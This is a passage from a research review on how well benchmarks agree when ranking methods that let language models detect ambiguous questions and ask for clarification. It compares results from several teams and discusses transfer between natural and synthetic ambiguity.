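APA, Kim and colleagues' training method, falls from second place to eighth on the F1 for ambiguous questions. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But this F1 favours methods that flag nearly everything, such as the frequency method. Ranking the methods by the average of the two F1 scores raises the correlation to 0.75. With Llama 2 7B, the correlation is 0.14 on the F1 for ambiguous questions and 0.69 on the average. The apparent agreement between the datasets therefore depends at least as much on the measure as on the model.

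The fall in APA's rank is also weak evidence about injected ambiguity. Kim and colleagues reported an F1 of 75.7 for APA with Llama 2 7B on the rewritten TriviaQA questions, while Lee and colleagues measured 25.5 with the same model and questions. The two teams may have trained the method on different data or recognised clarification requests differently. The labels also follow different rules, because Lee and colleagues relabelled the AmbigQA questions by their own stricter definition of ambiguity but kept the existing labels for the rewritten questions.

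Kim and colleagues found much closer agreement in their own results. They also tested nine methods, on the rewritten TriviaQA questions and on SituatedQA's place questions, which GPT-4o did not rewrite. For ambiguous questions, the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.92 with Llama 2 7B and 0.98 with Mistral 7B. Much of this agreement comes from the large gap between trained methods and the weakest prompts, which almost any test would detect, so it is weaker evidence that the two kinds of test would agree on models of similar ability.

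Lee and colleagues trained their method on QuireQA, so its results also give some evidence on whether the skill transfers from mostly natural to injected ambiguity. It did with Qwen2.5-14B, where the method's F1 for ambiguous questions was about 12 points higher than that of always asking on both datasets. With Llama 2 7B, it was 9 points higher on QuireQA but 6 points lower on the rewritten set.

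Transfer from injected to natural ambiguity matters more in practice, because developers can easily generate injected examples. The nearest evidence comes from Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game. Adding the synthetic episodes to the training data raised accuracy from 71 to 88 percent on a sample of 100 real episodes that needed at least two questions. But this also nearly tripled the training data, and the synthetic episodes kept people's wording. The model could also tell from the candidate list whether a request was ambiguous, since clear requests had only one object on it. The gain therefore shows that synthetic examples helped the model narrow down several candidates, but not that they taught it to notice ambiguity.
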